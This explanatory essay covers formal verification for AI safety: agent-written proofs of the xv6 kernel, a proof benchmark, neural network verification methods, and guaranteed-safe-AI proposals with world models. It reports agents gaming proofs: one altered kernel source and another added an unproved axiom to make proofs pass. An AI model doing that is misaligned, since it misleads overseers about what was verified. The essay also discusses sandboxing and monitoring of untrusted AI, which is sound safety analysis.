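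The length of a proof is a poor guide to its cost. seL4 has about 23 lines of original proof for every line of code, and xv6 has about 240. The xv6 figure includes computer-generated data and proofs about programs that run on the kernel, but the part about the kernel itself still has 109 lines of proof per line of code. This is partly because it deals with individual machine instructions, and partly because the agents spelled out steps that a person would have left to an automatic search, since explicit steps are faster to check. When an agent later moved the whole proof to Lean, it shrank by about half. The proof assistant checks the proof, so nobody has to read most of these lines, and their number matters much less than it did when people wrote them.

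### Where people still had to work

Agents were good at proving a function correct once someone had stated clearly what it should do, but bad at choosing the concepts in which to state it. For the file system, they described every operation in terms of the bytes on the disk, and their specifications became so long and fragile that they could not finish. The proofs succeeded after the agents were made to introduce the ideas of a file, a directory and a tree of directories. Similar problems arose with memory, interrupts, and starting and stopping processes.

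Concurrency, where several things happen at once, also needed human attention. For each piece of shared data, a person had to decide which part of the kernel had the right to change it and when that right passed to another part. This is obvious in the counter example, because whoever holds the lock may change the counter. It is harder in the file system, where a process can hold a file open after another process has deleted it, and several locks protect different parts of the record. Once the authors had settled the rules, agents could usually do the proofs.

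When the researchers gave an agent a task they did not fully understand themselves, it often produced more and more lemmas for days without getting closer to a result. They fixed this by stopping the agent, discarding its work and starting again with a more precise goal. Three parts of the project needed three attempts each: the kernel's memory tables, the safety of arbitrary user programs, and recovery after a crash.

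In one case, an agent was stuck until two other agents criticised its design. They exchanged drafts with it about ten times over a few hours, and it then finished the proof in about two hours. Agents may therefore take over some of the human work as people learn to organise them better.

The record also shows that running more agents could speed the project up only so far. As many as eight sessions ran at once, but the average was only 1.7 over the time when at least one was active. Revising a specification was especially slow. An agent would try a proof, find that a specification was too weak, change every file that depended on it, and then run into the next problem. Each round took about an hour, and nobody could work on later problems until they were found. Reviewing the design first helped because it could reveal several problems at once.

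### Proving the wrong theorem

A proof assistant guarantees that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but not that the theorem is the one people wanted. Late in the xv6 project, the researchers believed they had proved that files survive a crash, but their theorem assumed that the computer started with a fresh copy of the original disk after every power failure. Under that assumption a crash could never damage anything, so the theorem held vacuously and proved nothing about recovery.

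An agent had recorded this in a design document, in a long list of details that the authors had not read to the end. They found out only when they asked an agent to file away the documents for finished work, and it replied that crash safety was unfinished. Checking the proof further would not have helped, because every step was valid.

Agents also sometimes changed the problem when they could not solve it. While trying to prove that xv6 allocates new files safely, one agent altered the kernel's source code so that the proof would work. On another attempt, an agent added an axiom, a statement that the proof assistant accepts without proof. Neither attempt had identified the real obstacle, a bug elsewhere in the file system. The researchers noticed the altered code because agents had no permission to change the official version. They caught the axiom because an automatic report listed everything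 the main theorem assumed.

Precautions like these take little work, but reading the theorem itself takes more. The definitions that give the xv6 theorem its meaning run to 4,627 lines, not counting the 21,212 lines of the official processor model. About 1,600 of the 4,627 lines describe what may appear on the screen, and most of the rest describe memory and devices. The proof method greatly reduces the reading. Readers can skip most specifications of individual functions, because these only have to fit together, and the proof assistant rejects the final theorem if they don't. Even so, someone who wanted to check what was proved would have to understand definitions more than two-thirds as long as the kernel.

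### What the xv6 theorem leaves out

The theorem restricts what the system may print, but does not require it to print anything. A kernel that stopped responding after it started would satisfy the theorem. Kaashoek and Zeldovich proved only safety properties, which guarantee that nothing wrong happens, and no liveness properties, which guarantee that something eventually happens. They point out that anyone can run xv6 and see that it responds. This is good evidence for ordinary use, but like any test, it covers only the runs that were tried.

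The final theorem also does not rule out deadlock, in which two cores each wait forever for a lock that the other holds. The specifications prevent this in practice by making the kernel take its main type of lock in a fixed order. The kernel may also halt deliberately when it runs out of certain resources.

The xv6 project also did not prove that data cannot leak from one program to another, for example through the first program's effect on shared parts of the system. seL4's developers needed more than three person-years for their proof about information leaks, even with the rest of the work in place. Agents might now do it with less effort, but the xv6 project did not measure that.

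### Agents working without guidance

In the xv6 project, the researchers could step in whenever an agent went wrong. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tests how agents perform without that help. It uses 43 software projects translated into Lean, 30 from Python libraries and 13 from programs in languages suited to proof, with 743 functions and 2,705 specifications in total. People reviewed each translation. In the main version of the test, the agent receives a list of functions and the specifications they must meet, and has to write both the code and the proofs.

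One specification, for a bank, requires that if an account does not exist, creating it gives it a balance of zero. Taken alone, this would allow a program that also erased every other account. It would also hold for a program that reported every account as already existing, because the condition would never apply. The theorem would then be vacuous, much like the one about crashes in xv6. The benchmark therefore constrains each function with several specifications and counts a project as complete only when the agent has proved them all.

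The best combination of model and software tools completed 27 of the 43 projects, or 63%. On ten projects, every combination failed, even when the agents received working code and only had to write the proofs. On the hardest ones, the best agent did not prove a single specification. Agents failed mostly where a property depended on several parts of a program, or where a proof needed mathematical concepts specific to that project. They usually tried to prove each specification separately instead of building reusable lemmas, a weakness similar to the one that researchers had to correct by hand in the xv6 work.

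Agents that were free to write the code could replace a complicated algorithm with a simpler one that met the same specifications and was easier to prove correct. On harder projects, however, they rewrote code in ways that broke proofs elsewhere. A simpler algorithm may also be slower, and verification catches this only if the specification covers speed.

Ye and colleagues expected some of their specifications to be wrong, so they let an agent submit a proof that no program could meet a specification, or that the code they had supplied did not meet it. While they were preparing the benchmark, these proofs exposed several errors that human reviewers had missed. The method can find specifications that demand something impossible, but not those that demand too little, because a program can easily satisfy them.

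These results come from particular agents in a field that changes within months, so the 63% figure will probably soon be out of date. They suggest that the xv6 project depended heavily on its authors' interventions. Ordinary developers should not expect to give an agent a large program and get back a complete proof.

### The software around an AI model

AI developers also rely on a lot of conventional code. A sandbox confines the programs that a model writes or runs, access controls determine which files it can reach, and monitors record or block its actions. People can read this code and specify what it should do, much as they can with a kernel, so the lower cost of proof should apply to it too.

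xv6 includes a small sandbox, which the authors added to show that the kernel can contain programs that nobody has examined. A program inside it cannot open, create or delete files, or stop other programs. The proof considers every instruction that any program might execute, and shows that the program either continues within its own memory or hands control back to the kernel. One surprise was an instruction with which an ordinary program can put a processor core to sleep. This turned out to be safe because a timer wakes the core, but the authors had to extend their invariant to allow it.

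Because the proof assumes nothing about the program inside, it would also apply if that program ran a neural network. Developers could contain the program without proving anything about the network's weights, which requires different methods. Containment of this kind is probably the most useful thing software proof currently offers AI safety.

The proof rules out a sandboxed program corrupting the kernel, but the guarantee is narrow. The program can still write to files that another program opened for it. It can also print any text, including a convincing imitation of the system's own prompt, which could trick a user into typing a password. Once the program has run, the theorem therefore doesn't cover what appears on the screen until the computer restarts.

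The systems that run today's AI models are also much larger than xv6. The Linux kernel has tens of millions of lines of code, and a developer would also have to model the specialised processors that AI models depend on. At present, a developer would do better to prove a small component and put it at a critical boundary, as seL4's designers intended for their kernel, than to try to prove the whole system.

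Even for a small component, someone has to choose the property to prove. A rule like "this program may not write to that file" already has a clear meaning, and agents can now do much of the labour of proving it at a small fraction of seL4's cost. They can't prove that a program will "block any harmful command" until people define what counts as harm, which depends on effects outside the computer.

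## Proving properties of trained neural networks

People who prove properties of a kernel rely on knowing what its parts are for. For example, the people who wrote the invariant for the shared counter knew why the lock was there. The weights in a trained network have no stated purpose for a proof to rely on, and two networks that perform equally well after the same kind of training can have very different weights.

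Neural network verification therefore treats the finished weights as one large formula and computes guaranteed bounds on its output. The standard problem is to show that every input in a specified set produces an output in a specified set of safe outputs. Most verification programs look for a counterexample, an input in the set with an unsafe output, and prove the property if they can show that none exists.

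### A network with two units

Many networks are built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU passes on a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Consider a network with two of them:

f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), for x between −1 and 1

If x is 0.4, the first unit gives 0.4 and the second gives 0, so their sum is 0.4. If x is −0.4, the first gives 0 and the second gives 0.4, so the sum is again 0.4. The true range of the output is 0 to 1.

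Interval arithmetic bounds the output with the least computation, because it tracks only the lowest and highest value of each unit. Each unit here lies between 0 and 1, so the method bounds their sum between 0 and 2. This bound is valid but too loose, because the two units cannot both equal 1 unless x is 1 and −1 at once. Interval arithmetic therefore cannot prove that the output never exceeds 1, although the property is true.

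Splitting on the sign of x solves the problem because the network is linear within each case, so the bounds are exact. When x is positive or zero, the second unit is off and the output is x. When x is negative, the first unit is off and the output is −x. In both cases the output lies between 0 and 1.

Splitting takes a lot of computation because every ReLU can be on or off, so a network with *n* of them has up to 2ⁿ cases. For 300 units, that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Many combinations never occur (the two units in the example can't both be on), but ruling them out also takes some computation.

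A third approach bounds each unit with straight lines. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is at most (1 + x)/2, and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. Because both lines are expressed in terms of x, the x terms cancel when the lines are added. The sum is exactly 1, which proves the upper bound without any splitting. In a deeper network, the gaps between the lines and the true values accumulate from layer to layer, so some splitting is usually necessary.

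### Searching every case

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. The paper also introduced a program, Reluplex, that usually runs far faster than the worst case.

They tested it on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. The system had looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which was a lot for certified aircraft hardware. Its developers explored replacing the table with 45 networks totaling less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs and five inputs, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft. It scores five pieces of advice: stay on course, or turn weakly or strongly to the left or right. Earlier certification work had included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but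 measurements can always fall between the tested values.

Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard way to find out whether any set of numbers satisfies a list of linear conditions. It first satisfies the linear conditions while ignoring the ReLUs. It then corrects a ReLU whose output doesn't match its input, which may cause a violation elsewhere. It splits the problem into cases where a ReLU is "on" or "off" only after correcting that ReLU five times. After it had split on about a tenth of the ReLUs, tighter bounds often determined whether all the others were on or off.

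| Property | Networks | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never advise staying on course when the other aircraft is directly ahead | 42 | proved for all | 8 hours |
| Keep the score for staying on course good when the other aircraft is distant and much slower | 45 | proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
| Never rank staying on course last in similar conditions | 36 | proved for 1, counterexamples for 35 | 23 hours |
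| After advising "weak left" at large vertical separation, repeat it or advise staying on course | 1 | counterexample | 11 hours |
| Never advise a strong turn at large vertical separation | 1 | no answer | – |

The proof in the second row took about 1.5 million splits over 41 networks, a tiny fraction of the 2³⁰⁰ possible for each network. The counterexample in the fourth row confirmed a fault already seen in simulations, and the developers planned to retrain that network. The 35 counterexamples in the third row led to no repair because the developers decided that the networks' strong bias towards repeating their previous advice was acceptable, so the property needed changing instead.

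The time also depends heavily on how wide a range of inputs the property covers. In one test, Katz and colleagues took 6 seconds to prove that the advice stayed the same when every input changed by up to 0.01 from a chosen point. Proving the same for changes of up to 0.1 took about four hours, more than 2,000 times as long.

### Combining bounds with splitting

The leading verification programs now use a method called branch and bound. They first compute linear bounds on the network's output over the whole input set, and stop if these prove the property. If the bounds are too loose, the programs split the problem in two, either by dividing the input set or by fixing one ReLU as on or off, and compute new bounds for each half. They drop each branch where the property is proved and keep splitting the rest. Graphics processors can handle thousands of branches at a time.

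*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition whose main part had 3,373 problems on 467 networks. The winner, a branch-and-bound program called α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them (94%), proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The time limits for all the problems added up to 132 hours on one rented machine, including 116 seconds for each ACAS Xu problem.

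The 94% is a poor estimate of the share of real problems a verifier could solve, because the people who submit problems also set the time limits and often filter them by difficulty. In several sets, they removed properties that a simple method could prove, and in others they simplified the network so that the tools could handle it.

A network's size is also a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The largest in the competition, an image classifier called VGGNet16, has 138 million weights, but some of its 18 problems allow only a single pixel to change. The competition's vision transformers are closer in design to language models but have only 68,000 to 76,000 weights, in two or three layers. Their designers kept them small and replaced one standard component because transformers are hard to verify. The problems for these networks allow each colour value in a small picture to change by one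 level out of 255, and the networks classify only about 60% of unchanged pictures correctly.

Verifiers can also be wrong. The competition deducts 150 points for an incorrect answer and awards 10 for a correct one, but eight of the thirteen programs gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN did so once, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, did so 94 times. The organisers can usually detect a false proof only when another program finds a counterexample, so some false proofs may have gone unnoticed. In the long term, they want verifiers to produce proofs that a separate program can check, as proof assistants do for ordinary software.

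Most verifiers also treat a network's arithmetic as exact, whereas computers round. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) addresses this by applying ordinary software verifiers to the C code that runs a network, rounding included. Its largest networks have 170,000 weights. Proofs about larger networks normally depend on the unverified assumption that rounding doesn't matter.

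### Training a network to be provable

Developers can make a network easier to verify by using certified training. The training program computes bounds on the network's worst answer over a small region around each example, then adjusts the weights to improve both that worst case and the network's answer on the example itself. The trained network's bounds stay fairly tight.

The usual measure of success is certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves that no allowed change would alter the answer. Ladner and colleagues include figures for networks trained with a recent method and checked by α,β-CROWN, which had up to 1,000 seconds per image:

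| Images and largest change to each colour value | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | No answer in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2 levels of 255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 levels of 255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1 level of 255 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

CIFAR-10 contains small pictures in ten categories, such as cats and lorries, and TinyImageNet has 200 categories. Networks trained without regard for proof classify well over 90% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. The first drawback of certified training is therefore a large loss of accuracy on unaltered pictures, which grows with the size of the alterations that developers want to prove cannot change the network's answer.

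The last column helps separate two reasons for the gap between ordinary and certified accuracy. In the first row, the gap is 17.5 percentage points. The verifier ran out of time on 6.6 of those points, and on the other 10.9 the network's answer really can change. In the second row, lack of time explains only 1.3 of the 21.7 points. More computing would close part of the gap, but most of it reflects weaknesses in the networks.

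The amount of computing matters more for a wider version of the first network. Its ordinary accuracy is higher, at 85.4%, but its certified accuracy is lower, at 60.3%, and verification gave no answer for 14.3% of the images. The wider network may well be the more robust of the two, but that can't be proved with this amount of computing. Across all six networks in this set, the unanswered cases alone used about 830 hours of computing.

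### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing uses only the network's outputs, so it can work on networks of almost any size. The developer runs the network on many copies of an image, each with random noise added, and takes the most common answer. The guarantee applies to this whole procedure, called the smoothed classifier, and not to the original network.

Suppose the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the network answers "cat" for a share *p* of all possible noisy copies, where *p* is more than half. Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019 that the smoothed answer stays "cat" for every change to the image smaller than

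R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

R is the straight-line distance between the two images, with each colour value as a coordinate. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.975) is about 1.96. In the worst case, a flat boundary separates "cat" from everything else. If that boundary is at distance R from the image, a share Φ(R/σ) of the noisy copies falls on the "cat" side, and solving for R gives the formula.

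Nobody can measure *p* exactly, so the developer estimates a lower limit from samples. If all *n* copies give the same answer, then with 99.9% confidence *p* is at least 0.001^(1/n). This limits the radius even for a network that never wavers:

| Noisy copies per image | Largest radius that can be certified |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ |
| 1,000,000 | 4.35σ |

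Going from 100,000 copies to a million takes ten times as much computation and increases the radius by only 14%. More noise also increases the radius, but makes the images harder to recognise and so reduces accuracy. With colour values between 0 and 1 and σ at 0.25, 100,000 copies can certify a radius of at most 0.95. For a CIFAR-10 picture, this radius covers a change of up to four levels in every colour value.

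Smoothing mainly adds computation rather than calendar time, because a developer can run the copies in parallel. The smoothed system also has to process many copies of each input in normal use, which would take a lot of computation for a large model. Each guarantee covers one input and its neighbours, as in most image problems in VNN-COMP.

### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

A trained network has no design to base a proof on, but researchers can sometimes work out how it produces its answers. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used such an explanation in place of a design. They studied a very small transformer, with about 8,300 weights, trained to name the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The 151 copies they trained from different random starting points averaged 99.92% accuracy.

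The property to be proved is the network's accuracy over all inputs, which is broader than robustness around one example. An input of four numbers, each with 64 possible values, can take 64⁴, or about 17 million, forms, so a computer can try them all. This counts as a proof and gives the exact accuracy, but each extra number in the input multiplies the work by at least 64.

The researchers examined the weights and found that the transformer attends more to larger numbers and then copies whatever it attends to. Each step up in size increases the attention about 3.4 times, and the order of the numbers hardly matters. This explanation makes shorter proofs possible. The researchers could show that this kind of transformer must handle a sequence correctly if it correctly handles certain simpler sequences, each containing at most three different numbers. They then had to check only the simpler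 ones.

| Kind of proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy proved, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Check only sequences with up to three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also replace parts of the calculation with cheap worst-case bounds | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, without one technique for tightening the bounds | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. Making the proof another 16 times shorter lowers the guaranteed accuracy by 25 more points. The explanation is only approximately true, and a proof has to allow for the worst case in everything it leaves out. Some of the shortest proofs guaranteed an accuracy of almost zero. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee was generally better when the explanation fitted the network more closely.

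Gross and colleagues identify the accumulation of small errors as the main obstacle. The matrix that determines how much attention the network pays to each input is the product of several smaller matrices. Simplifying the whole product caused little error. When they simplified each factor separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst possible way, their bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the true error, which made the proof useless. In practice the errors mostly cancel out, but there may be no short explanation of why. This is a bad sign for large models, which have many more layers in which errors can combine.

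### Language models

Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) write in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* that most attempts to verify language models still rely on probing and testing. They relate transformers to weighted automata, an older mathematical model for which verification methods exist, but this work is so far mainly theoretical. Other researchers have obtained numerical bounds on real language models, for narrow properties only.

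*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies bound propagation to GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million weights. GPT-2 turns each word or piece of a word, called a token, into a list of numbers before processing it. The property to be verified is that the model predicts the same next token when these numbers change slightly. For changes of up to 0.002, the method certified 40% of 50 samples. It computes its bounds by estimating the effect of a change and multiplying the estimate by a safety factor. A factor of 1.5 certified 54% of samples, but some of the certificates were false. With a factor of 2, the checks found no errors. The result is a well-tested estimate rather than a proof, because nothing guarantees that a factor of 2 is large enough for other samples. It also doesn't cover changes of wording, because replacing a word changes its numbers by more than 0.002.

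*BlockCert* (2025) studies simplified replacements for parts of a transformer. A theorem checked in Lean bounds the total error, given the error of each part and the most that each later part could amplify it. If each of 20 layers could double an error, an initial error could grow by a factor of about a million. For real models, the method takes the errors from recorded inputs and certifies limits on amplification only near particular inputs, for selected parts of a small model, TinyLlama. The paper claims no guarantee for all inputs.

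Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, reached much larger models, with 4 to 70 billion weights, by bounding the probability that a model's response to one fixed prompt passes a given check, for instance that it doesn't reveal private information. A model produces a response one token at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. BEAVER keeps a list of unfinished responses. It takes the most probable one, runs the model once to get the probabilities of the next token, and adds all the continuations to the list. It applies the check to each response once it is complete.

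Suppose BEAVER has found complete responses to a prompt that pass with a total probability of 70% and others that fail with a total of 5%. The remaining 25% belongs to responses it has not finished exploring, so the chance of passing is between 70%, if all of those fail, and 95%, if they all pass. These bounds are valid no matter when the search stops. If the developer requires a 99% chance of passing, the 95% upper bound already proves the prompt too risky.

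Proving a prompt safe is much harder than proving it unsafe. BEAVER can show that a prompt misses a 99% requirement by finding failing responses with a total probability of just over 1%, but to show that the prompt meets the requirement, it must find passing responses that add up to 99%. If each token in a 100-token response had a probability of 0.9, the whole response would have a probability of less than 1 in 37,000, so reaching a total of even one half would take almost 19,000 such responses. The amount of computation therefore depends on the length and variety of the responses as well as on the size of the model.

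Wadhwa and colleagues report that BEAVER identified up to 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a sampling method with valid bounds, while running the model fewer times. They also tested prompts made with adversarial instructions drawn at random from a chosen collection. For every task and model, at least 42% of the instructions in the collection led to a risky prompt, with 95% confidence. A developer can use these results to decide against releasing a model, but they fall far short of proving that a model is safe for all prompts.

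### Computing limits and missing properties

Two different obstacles limit what anyone can prove about a network, and faster computers would remove only one of them.

For some properties, the only obstacle is the amount of computation required. "This model never prints this password, whatever the prompt" is a precise statement, and a simple program can check it for any single response. But GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about 4 × 10³⁷ possible eight-token prompts, too many to try. A proof would need bounds that cover huge numbers of prompts together and stay tight through every layer. Current methods can't provide such bounds for a model of useful size, but better algorithms might.

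For other properties, nobody can say precisely what to prove. To prove that a classifier recognises every picture of a cat, a developer would need an exact definition of which pictures show cats. People train a network for this task because they can't write one. Robustness requirements avoid this problem by starting with a picture that a person has already labelled and requiring the network's answer to stay the same when the picture changes slightly. This is useful, but a robust network can still misclassify most new pictures. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* deliberately calls such requirements "properties" rather than "specifications", which is fair because they cover only a small part of what users want.

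One of the VNN-COMP problem sets applies this to text, using two small classifiers, one of which recognises when a user asks whether a chatbot is human. The designers reworded each question in many ways, used a language model to turn every version into 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box around the results. The verifier then proves that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box. This is quick because the classifier has only about 4,000 weights. The weak point is the step from "questions with the same meaning" to a box, because a new rewording may fall outside the box and the proof doesn't cover the language model that produces the numbers.

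ACAS Xu was well suited to proof because it avoided both obstacles. The networks were small, five measurements described the situation, and engineers could state in advance what good advice looked like. Proof is feasible today for networks of that kind, and perhaps for small classifiers that guard one well-defined boundary of a larger system. It is not feasible for the claim that a large language model does what its developers intend, because that claim faces both obstacles. Even with unlimited computing, there would be no formal statement of the claim to prove.

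### What AI agents can contribute

Agents made the xv6 proof cheap by writing the lemmas that people would otherwise have written. Neural network verifiers already run without anyone writing lemmas, and most of their cost is machine time, so cheaper proof writing saves less here.

AI coding agents do help with building the verifiers. Two researchers built Vibecheck, the runner-up in VNN-COMP 2026, with Claude Code over two months. It settled 3,108 problems, only 56 fewer than α,β-CROWN, which has years of research behind it, and it is not on the organisers' list of programs that gave incorrect answers. This is strong evidence that agents can quickly reproduce the best known methods, but not that they can avoid the exponential worst case, since Vibecheck combines mostly familiar techniques.

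Agents could contribute more to compact proofs, because people had to find the explanation and design the 102 proof strategies that Gross and colleagues tried. Each strategy then worked on all 151 copies of the transformer without being redesigned. A developer who retrained a model might therefore be able to run the same proof again, without the year of repairs that one change to seL4 required, as long as the new model had learned the same mechanism. Agents could search for explanations and strategies on larger models, but they would face the same accumulation of errors.

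Agents can also avoid trained weights. In *Spec2Weights* (2026), a language model writes the weights of a small network directly from a specification, and a certificate identifies the inputs for which the network is exact. This gives the network an explicit design, which trained networks lack, but it works only for tasks that someone can specify completely, such as calculating a tax. The network still receives its certificate if the tax schedule is out of date, and it fails without warning outside the certified range.

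## Specifying safe behaviour and modelling the world

A developer who can't prove that a network behaves well may still be able to check its actions. If a small program examines each action in advance and blocks the unsafe ones, a proof has to cover only that program, not the network's billions of weights. But someone has to define "unsafe" precisely, and the program needs a way to predict what each action will lead to.

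Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, build a guarantee of this kind from three components:

- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings;
- a *safety specification*, which defines the acceptable effects;
- a *verifier*, which proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

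Dalrymple and colleagues call a system with such a guarantee "guaranteed safe AI". The verifier can work before deployment, by proving properties of a controller simple enough to analyse, or during use, by checking each output before it takes effect. Checking outputs doesn't require anyone to understand the AI system that produces them. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a readable world model may be easier to build than a readable AI system, much as the rules of chess are simpler than a strategy for winning.

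### A warehouse robot

Suppose an AI planner steers a robot cart around a warehouse, and the cart must not strike anyone. No controller can prevent all contact, because a person can walk into a parked cart. The cart can meet the weaker requirement of being stationary whenever it touches a person.

To meet this condition, the cart must always leave itself room to stop. Let *d* be the measured distance to the nearest person, *e* the largest error in that measurement, *v* the cart's speed, *t* the delay before it brakes, *b* its deceleration and *u* the top speed of a person. In the worst case, the person walks straight towards the cart until it stops. The cart may therefore drive on only if

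d > e + vt + v²/(2b) + u(t + v/b)

The terms in the middle, vt + v²/(2b), are the distance the cart covers before it stops, and the last term is the distance the person covers. For a cart and a person both moving at 2 metres per second, with a delay of 0.25 seconds, a deceleration of 2 metres per second squared and a measurement error of 0.1 metres, the cart needs 4.1 metres.

The planner proposes a movement, and a small checking program evaluates the formula for the proposed speed. If the formula holds, the cart makes the movement. If not, a backup controller applies the brakes. The delay *t* includes the time until the next check, so every approved movement leaves enough room to brake afterwards. The cart starts at rest, and it follows step by step that it can always stop in time. This is an invariant like the one for the shared counter. As long as the model is right, nothing the planner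 proposes can make the cart hit anyone, though a bad planner can make the cart useless.

Different people have to check the different parts of the model:

| Part | Assumption | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | They detect everyone in view, with an error of at most 0.1 m | Sensor engineers, using people who crouch, carry boxes or wear dark clothes |
| People | Nobody moves faster than 2 m/s | Safety staff, using recordings from the warehouse |
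| Brakes | They slow the cart by at least 2 m/s² | Mechanical engineers, using the heaviest load on the slipperiest floor |
| Faults | The brakes engage if the power or a sensor fails | Reliability engineers, using failure records and deliberate faults |
| Timing | Braking starts within 0.25 s | Software engineers, partly by proof |
| Checking program | It evaluates the formula correctly | A proof assistant |

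Most of this work is measurement, and a better proof would not replace it. The cart normally needs 4.1 metres, but it needs 7.1 if spilled oil halves the braking force, or 7.9 if someone runs at 5 metres per second. The engineers also have to decide how to allow for people the sensors can't detect. The cautious choice is to assume that someone is standing just out of sight at every blind corner, and to slow the cart until it can stop within the space its sensors cover. At half a metre per second, it needs only 1.3 metres.

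The condition also leaves out many ways the cart could hurt people, such as dropping its load on someone, knocking over a shelf or blocking a fire exit. Each danger needs its own condition and probably an addition to the model. A separate condition has to require useful work, because a cart that never moves is safe by this definition, just as a kernel that prints nothing satisfies the xv6 theorem.

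### Doubt about the model

The guarantee applies to the real warehouse only if the model does. Harm can happen either while the model holds or while it fails, so

P(harm) ≤ P(harm, if the model holds) + P(the model fails)

Suppose the verifier shows that the probability of harm is at most one in a million if the model is right, and the engineers think there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong in some way that matters. The bound on harm is then 1.0001%. Making the verifier's limit a thousand times smaller would leave the bound at about 1%, while halving the chance that the model is wrong would roughly halve it. The true risk may be much lower, because a wrong model often does no damage, as when someone runs unexpectedly down an aisle with no cart in it. But the engineers can't claim a lower figure without evidence about what happens when the model fails, and the 1% comes from data or judgement.

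Dalrymple and colleagues give a version for systems that act repeatedly. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that provably meets its specification in the model will meet it in reality for *n* steps with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

A cart that checks its movements ten times a second takes 288,000 steps in an eight-hour day. Even if ε is one in a million, the guarantee for the whole day is only about 75%. To reach 99.9%, the engineers would have to show that the model fails in no more than about one step in 288 million.

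Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using a monitor that compares the model's predictions with what happens and hands over to a backup system when they disagree. They also suggest that developers authorise the AI for a limited period and verify it again before extending the authorisation. The cart's guarantee for one minute is 99.94%, but repeating a one-minute guarantee all day brings back the full risk unless someone learns something about the model between periods. A backup system also needs a safe state to fall back on. Stopping is safe for the cart but not for a self-driving car in fast traffic.

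### The case for feasibility

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) make the most ambitious case in *Provably safe systems*. They claim that people can model physical, digital and even social systems precisely enough to define which actions are allowed. People could then require any AI, however hard to understand, to supply a proof that each action it recommends is safe. They expect this to become routine as AI gets better at proving theorems.

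Their argument relies on letting a powerful, untrusted AI search for the proofs, because the program that checks them can be a few hundred lines of code that people can read. Dalrymple and colleagues, who include Tegmark and Omohundro, add that developers could train this AI only on mathematics and computer science, so that it would know little about the outside world. The xv6 project supports leaving the search to untrusted agents, but not the claim about social systems, because it modelled only a computer.

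Some useful tasks need only a simple model. Dalrymple and colleagues list computers that nobody can log into without the right credentials, AI chips that stop working outside a permitted area or after a set time, and DNA synthesisers that cannot make certain pathogens. These would be worth having even if the larger programme failed.

### Objections and replies

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* (2024) that the real world is too messy for strong guarantees. Physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules that a proof could start from. Even with such rules, he thinks, it would be very hard to get accurate enough models and data about the starting conditions. He finds it puzzling that advocates of verification mostly dismiss limits that engineers have understood for decades.

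Dalrymple and colleagues accept part of this. They note that even a perfect theory of physics would not be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic to people, because that also depends on facts about human cells. They answer that a model needs only enough detail for its specification, and can represent unknowns as a wide range of possibilities. The cart's engineers, for example, need a lower limit on braking and can do without a theory of friction. Dickson's point about data still applies, because someone has to find that limit for the actual floor, but finding it for a warehouse is ordinary engineering.

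*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who says a safety proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physics is next revised. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that current theories are extremely reliable under everyday conditions, and that a specification can forbid the system to leave those conditions. This is a good answer, because no foreseeable revision of physics would change how a cart brakes. Goertzel's other worry, that a provable design might need an infeasible amount of computing, is harder to address. The proposed remedy is to build coarse models out of finer ones, just as scientists treat water as a fluid without tracking its molecules, but nobody has done this for a system as complicated as a city or a human body.

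Biology shows the difficulty best. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic says that some proposals would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Whether he is right about DNA synthesisers depends on the specification. A machine needs only a correct comparison program to refuse every sequence on a fixed list, but to refuse every sequence that could help to make a pathogen, it needs a model of how molecular structure causes disease. Dalrymple and colleagues include this second specification among their examples too. Only the first is realistic today, and it does not protect against dangerous sequences missing from the list.

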